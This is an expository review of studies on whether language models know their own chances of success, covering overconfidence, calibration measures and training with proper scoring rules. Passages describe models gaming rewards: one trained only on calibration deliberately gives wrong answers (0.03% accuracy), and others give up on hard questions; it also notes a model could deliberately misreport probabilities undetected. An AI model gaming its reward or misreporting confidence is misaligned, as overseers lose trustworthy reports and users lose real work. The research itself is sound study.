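A language model usually faces no penalty for telling a user that it is more likely to complete a task than it is, whereas a hypothesis in an auction loses money when the reward falls short of its estimate. If a model estimates an 80% chance of success on each of many tasks and fails most of them, it may have misjudged its ability. The estimates may also be unrelated to how the model decides what to attempt, or training may have rewarded high numbers regardless of accuracy. Comparing estimates with results shows that the estimates are wrong, but finding out why takes other experiments.

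### Paid work with a penalty for failure

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although the prompt warned that failing after predicting success would have very bad consequences. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

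Estimates that are too high can still help a principal choose between tasks, as long as they are higher for the tasks the model will solve. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model whose estimates were 90% for every task it solved and 80% for every other task would have an AUROC of 1, even if it solved few. Most of the models scored above 0.5.

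In a second experiment, each model saw nine contracts, one after another. For each one, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining earned nothing. Barkan and colleagues built 512 such sequences, mostly from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that they had all failed, so that half of the contracts were winnable. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect choices would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

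The models could see the results of their earlier contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. From about the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only half of the offers, which raised its profit, but it did not get better at telling winnable contracts from the rest. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. At the end, every model's average stated chance of success was still above 50%.

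### Reasonable choices based on bad estimates

Suppose a contract pays $1 for success and loses $1 for failure. A model that gives itself an 80% chance of success expects to gain $0.80 − $0.20 = $0.60 by accepting. If it succeeds on only half of such contracts, it breaks even on average. Accepting was the right choice given the model's estimate, but that estimate was too high. Barkan and colleagues found this pattern in all the models.

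They reasoned that a rational model should accept only the contracts whose estimated chance of success is above some threshold, which may depend on its profit so far. For each level of profit, they found the threshold that best fitted the model's choices. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

The thresholds also imply a utility function, because a model should be indifferent about a contract at its threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70% when the model has made no profit, and gaining the first dollar adds 1 unit of utility. If losing a dollar subtracts x units, then 0.7 × 1 = 0.3x, so x is about 2.3. By this measure, all the models were risk-averse. Their risk aversion explains how a small drop in the stated chances could lead a model to decline many more contracts.

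The consistent thresholds are good evidence that the models' estimates and decisions are related. The utility functions add little further evidence, because any thresholds between 0% and 100% imply a function that rises with profit. The models also wrote each estimate and decision in the same reply, so they may have made the decision fit the estimate they had just written. Some of the apparent risk aversion may come from the prompt, which told them to decline any contract they weren't confident about. The experiment could detect estimates that were inaccurate or unrelated to the decisions, but it could not show why the estimates were too high.

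### Estimates during and after long tasks

For longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix faults in real software. Each model could take up to 70 steps per problem and stated its chance of success after every step. All were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, so their AUROC improved at first. Their confidence then rose slowly on problems they went on to fail, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than after the first step. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

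*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had a second copy of each model judge the first copy's work on 100 harder software tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after seeing the finished work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

Copies that saw only the task and the existing code ranked the tasks slightly better than copies that saw the finished work, but the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the judge from how hard the task is.

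Estimates made partway through a task can be realistic on average without distinguishing successes from failures. The average estimate for Claude's work fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. The halfway average was fairly close to the true success rate of 27%, but the estimates at that point had an AUROC of only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence fell by an average of 46 percentage points on the successes, slightly more than the 38 points on the failures.

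Asking the judges to look for bugs made their estimates less overconfident. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates fell by about 11 percentage points on successes and 12 on failures, so a principal with past results could have made the same correction without the extra work. The other two models' estimates fell more on failures than on successes, which would make them more informative, but the sample was too small to be sure.

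### Measurements on newer models

The problem persists in newer models. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). They removed 13 that were unclear, already solved or wrongly stated. For the other 87, the model's average estimate of its chance of success was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its average squared error was 0.351, compared with 0.25 for stating 50% every time.

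The optimizer's curse probably accounts for some of this gap, because the model chose conjectures for which its estimates were high, so the experiment doesn't show how overconfident the model is about problems it didn't choose. The estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures for which it had estimated at least a 75% chance of success, and five of the other 70.

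*Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on command-line tasks and asked them to estimate their chances of success before they started. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its rate by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the models lowered their estimates by less than their success rates fell, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

A model's confidence in an answer it has already given can be more accurate, but not reliably. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was correct on 95% of the 97 answers for which it stated at least 90% confidence, but on only 65% of the 20 for which it stated confidence in the 80s. GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for almost all its answers, so its confidence was little help in telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

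*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested a harder judgment, about the age of an answer's author. Fable 5's confidence correlated weakly with being right (0.12). The correlation was about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model's record on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to how much to trust its confidence on another.

### Do stated probabilities account for decisions?

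A model's estimate can be accurate and still have little to do with what the model does. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed two tests of whether a model's decisions fit its stated probabilities, neither of which requires knowing the model's utility function. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, where the model could not see its stated probability, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

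The first test checks whether a model's decisions contain information about patients that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model states a 40% probability of a condition for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses half of them with it. If 40% of each half have the condition, the decisions add no information. But if 60% of the diagnosed patients have it and only 20% of the others do, the decisions used evidence that the stated probability did not reflect.

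The test works without a known utility function because a rational model's utilities affect how it responds to a probability, not which patients are ill. A model whose utilities heavily penalize missed illnesses will diagnose more people, but among patients with the same probability, its diagnoses will be no better than chance. The probabilities don't have to be accurate either. If only 20% of the patients in each half had the condition, the 40% would be wrong, but the model would still pass.

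The test assumes that the model's utilities depend only on its decision and on whether the patient has the condition. A model that assigned lower utility to diagnosing young people could fail the test, because age is related to illness. Yamin and colleagues count such a tendency as part of the model's belief, since no data on the model's decisions could distinguish it from a belief.

The second test checks whether decisions shift consistently as the stated probability rises. With two possible decisions, the share of patients diagnosed should keep rising. With three, the share of patients for whom the model declines to decide may rise and then fall, so the test gives each decision a weight between 0 and 1. For example, ruling the condition out might count as 0, declining as 0.5 and diagnosing as 1. If the shares of these decisions are 80%, 20% and 0% at low stated probabilities and 30%, 50%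 and 20% at higher ones, the average weight rises from 0.1 to 0.45. The model passes if, for some choice of weights, this average never falls across five groups of patients sorted by stated probability.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using 200 patients in each of four medical settings. The table shows how much adding the model's decision to its stated probability improved predictions of the patient's true condition. The last column gives the number of models whose decisions clearly shifted with the stated probability.

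| Setting | Average reduction in squared error | Clear shift in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 16% | 3 of 4 |
| Crying in children | 5% | 4 of 4 |
| Fever in children | 2% | 2 of 4 |
| Diabetes | 8% | none |

Every model failed the first test in every setting, because a statistical test found some extra information in the decisions in all 16 combinations of model and setting. But the failures were usually small. Across the four settings, the average reduction was 15% for Llama and about 5 or 6% for each of the other models. The diabetes figure comes almost entirely from Llama, at about 30%. On the second test, only Llama's decisions about fever clearly moved the wrong way. Six other combinations, including all four for diabetes, were too close to call.

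Yamin and colleagues prove that the two tests cover everything this kind of data can show. A model that passes both behaves the same as some roughly rational agent that believes the stated numbers. But they acknowledge that a model could pass while deliberately misreporting. For example, a model that always added ten points to its real probability would pass, because the higher numbers contain the same information in the same order. Even a model that stated 30% whenever it believed 70% would pass, because the tests allow for any utilities, including a preference for wrong diagnoses.

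The researchers also told the four models that squared error would determine their score. Three models' stated probabilities changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the question, and Llama's changed more. Mentioning a proper scoring rule in a prompt may therefore do little, but training can apply the rule directly.

### Training with a proper score

Developers often train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess then costs nothing, and the stated confidence does not affect the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence from this reward. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m is the stated confidence, the new reward is

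y − (m − y)² = 2my − m²,

since y² is the same as y. This is twice the decision scoring rule my − m²/2, with possible answers as the options, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging over users with different thresholds for preferring no answer to a risky one.

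Rewarding a model only for accurate confidence again favors the predictable option. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being correct and it reports 30% confidence, its expected squared error is 0.21. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0% confidence, its error is 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with this kind of reward in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The model answered 0.03% of easy mathematics questions correctly, compared with 95% when it was rewarded only for correct answers.

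Adding a reward for correctness stops a model from giving up on hard questions only if the reward is large enough. If squared error has twice the weight of correctness, the expected reward for an honest answer with probability p of being correct is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half, so the model gains by giving up on harder questions. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, this weighting lowered accuracy on one set of reading questions from 63% to 53% for the easy ones and from 21% to 10% for the hard ones. Accuracy hardly changed on one set of mathematics problems but fell to almost zero on another. Their general condition for avoiding the problem matches the one for decision scoring rules. The reward for a correct answer must never be lower than the reward for a wrong one, and the difference must never shrink as the stated confidence rises.

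### What carries over to unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on reading questions, some of which lacked the passages needed to answer them, and tested it on six other sets of questions. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks |
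|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| The same, minus squared error | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

On the trained task, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error and hardly affected accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, it halved the error compared with ordinary training, but the remaining error was 21 percentage points, which Damani and colleagues still consider high. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be correct. A proper score gives the model the highest expected reward for reporting its actual chance of success on the training questions, but it doesn't guarantee accurate estimates on other tasks.

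The last two models in the table differed mainly in their reward, so comparing them shows that training incentives can shape stated confidence. The tests of Yamin and colleagues could not show this. Tan and colleagues found further evidence when they compared proper rules that penalize overconfidence more with proper rules that penalize underconfidence more. The trained models tended to lean towards the error that was penalized less. None of these experiments rewarded a model for winning approval, so they do not measure the kind of exaggeration that a raised approval bar has to allow for.

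The training method can also change the incentive. One common method generates several attempts at a question and divides their rewards by the standard deviation within the group. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, show that this can distort a proper score. Suppose an event has a 70% probability and all the attempts state roughly that. The squared error then changes by about 0.6 per unit of change in the report if the event happens, and by 1.4 if it does not. The rewards are therefore less spread out when the event happens, and dividing by the spread magnifies them. Training then pushes the reports towards

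(0.7/0.6)/(0.7/0.6 + 0.3/1.4) ≈ 0.84,

and the target rises further as the reports do. Ye and colleagues left out the division when they trained a model to search for news and forecast real events. On later events, its average squared error, summed over the possible outcomes, fell from 0.73 to 0.63.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied a proper score to whole tasks instead of single answers. A small model attempted household tasks in a text-based game and stated its chance of eventual success at every step. Training rewarded both success and a small squared error in the stated chance. This reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, while the model still completed about 20% of the tasks.

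Much of this improvement came from learning how rarely the model succeeds. Its average stated chance of success fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, since failed attempts tend to be longer. The estimates also got better at separating successful attempts from failed ones, with the AUROC in the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

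Hathidara then compared several attempts at the same task and found no clear improvement in how well the estimates separated successful attempts from failed ones. In a second game they improved, but only in the early steps. The training had mainly taught the model to recognize which tasks it would fail. That would help a principal decide which tasks to give to someone else, but not which of several attempts at a task to stop.
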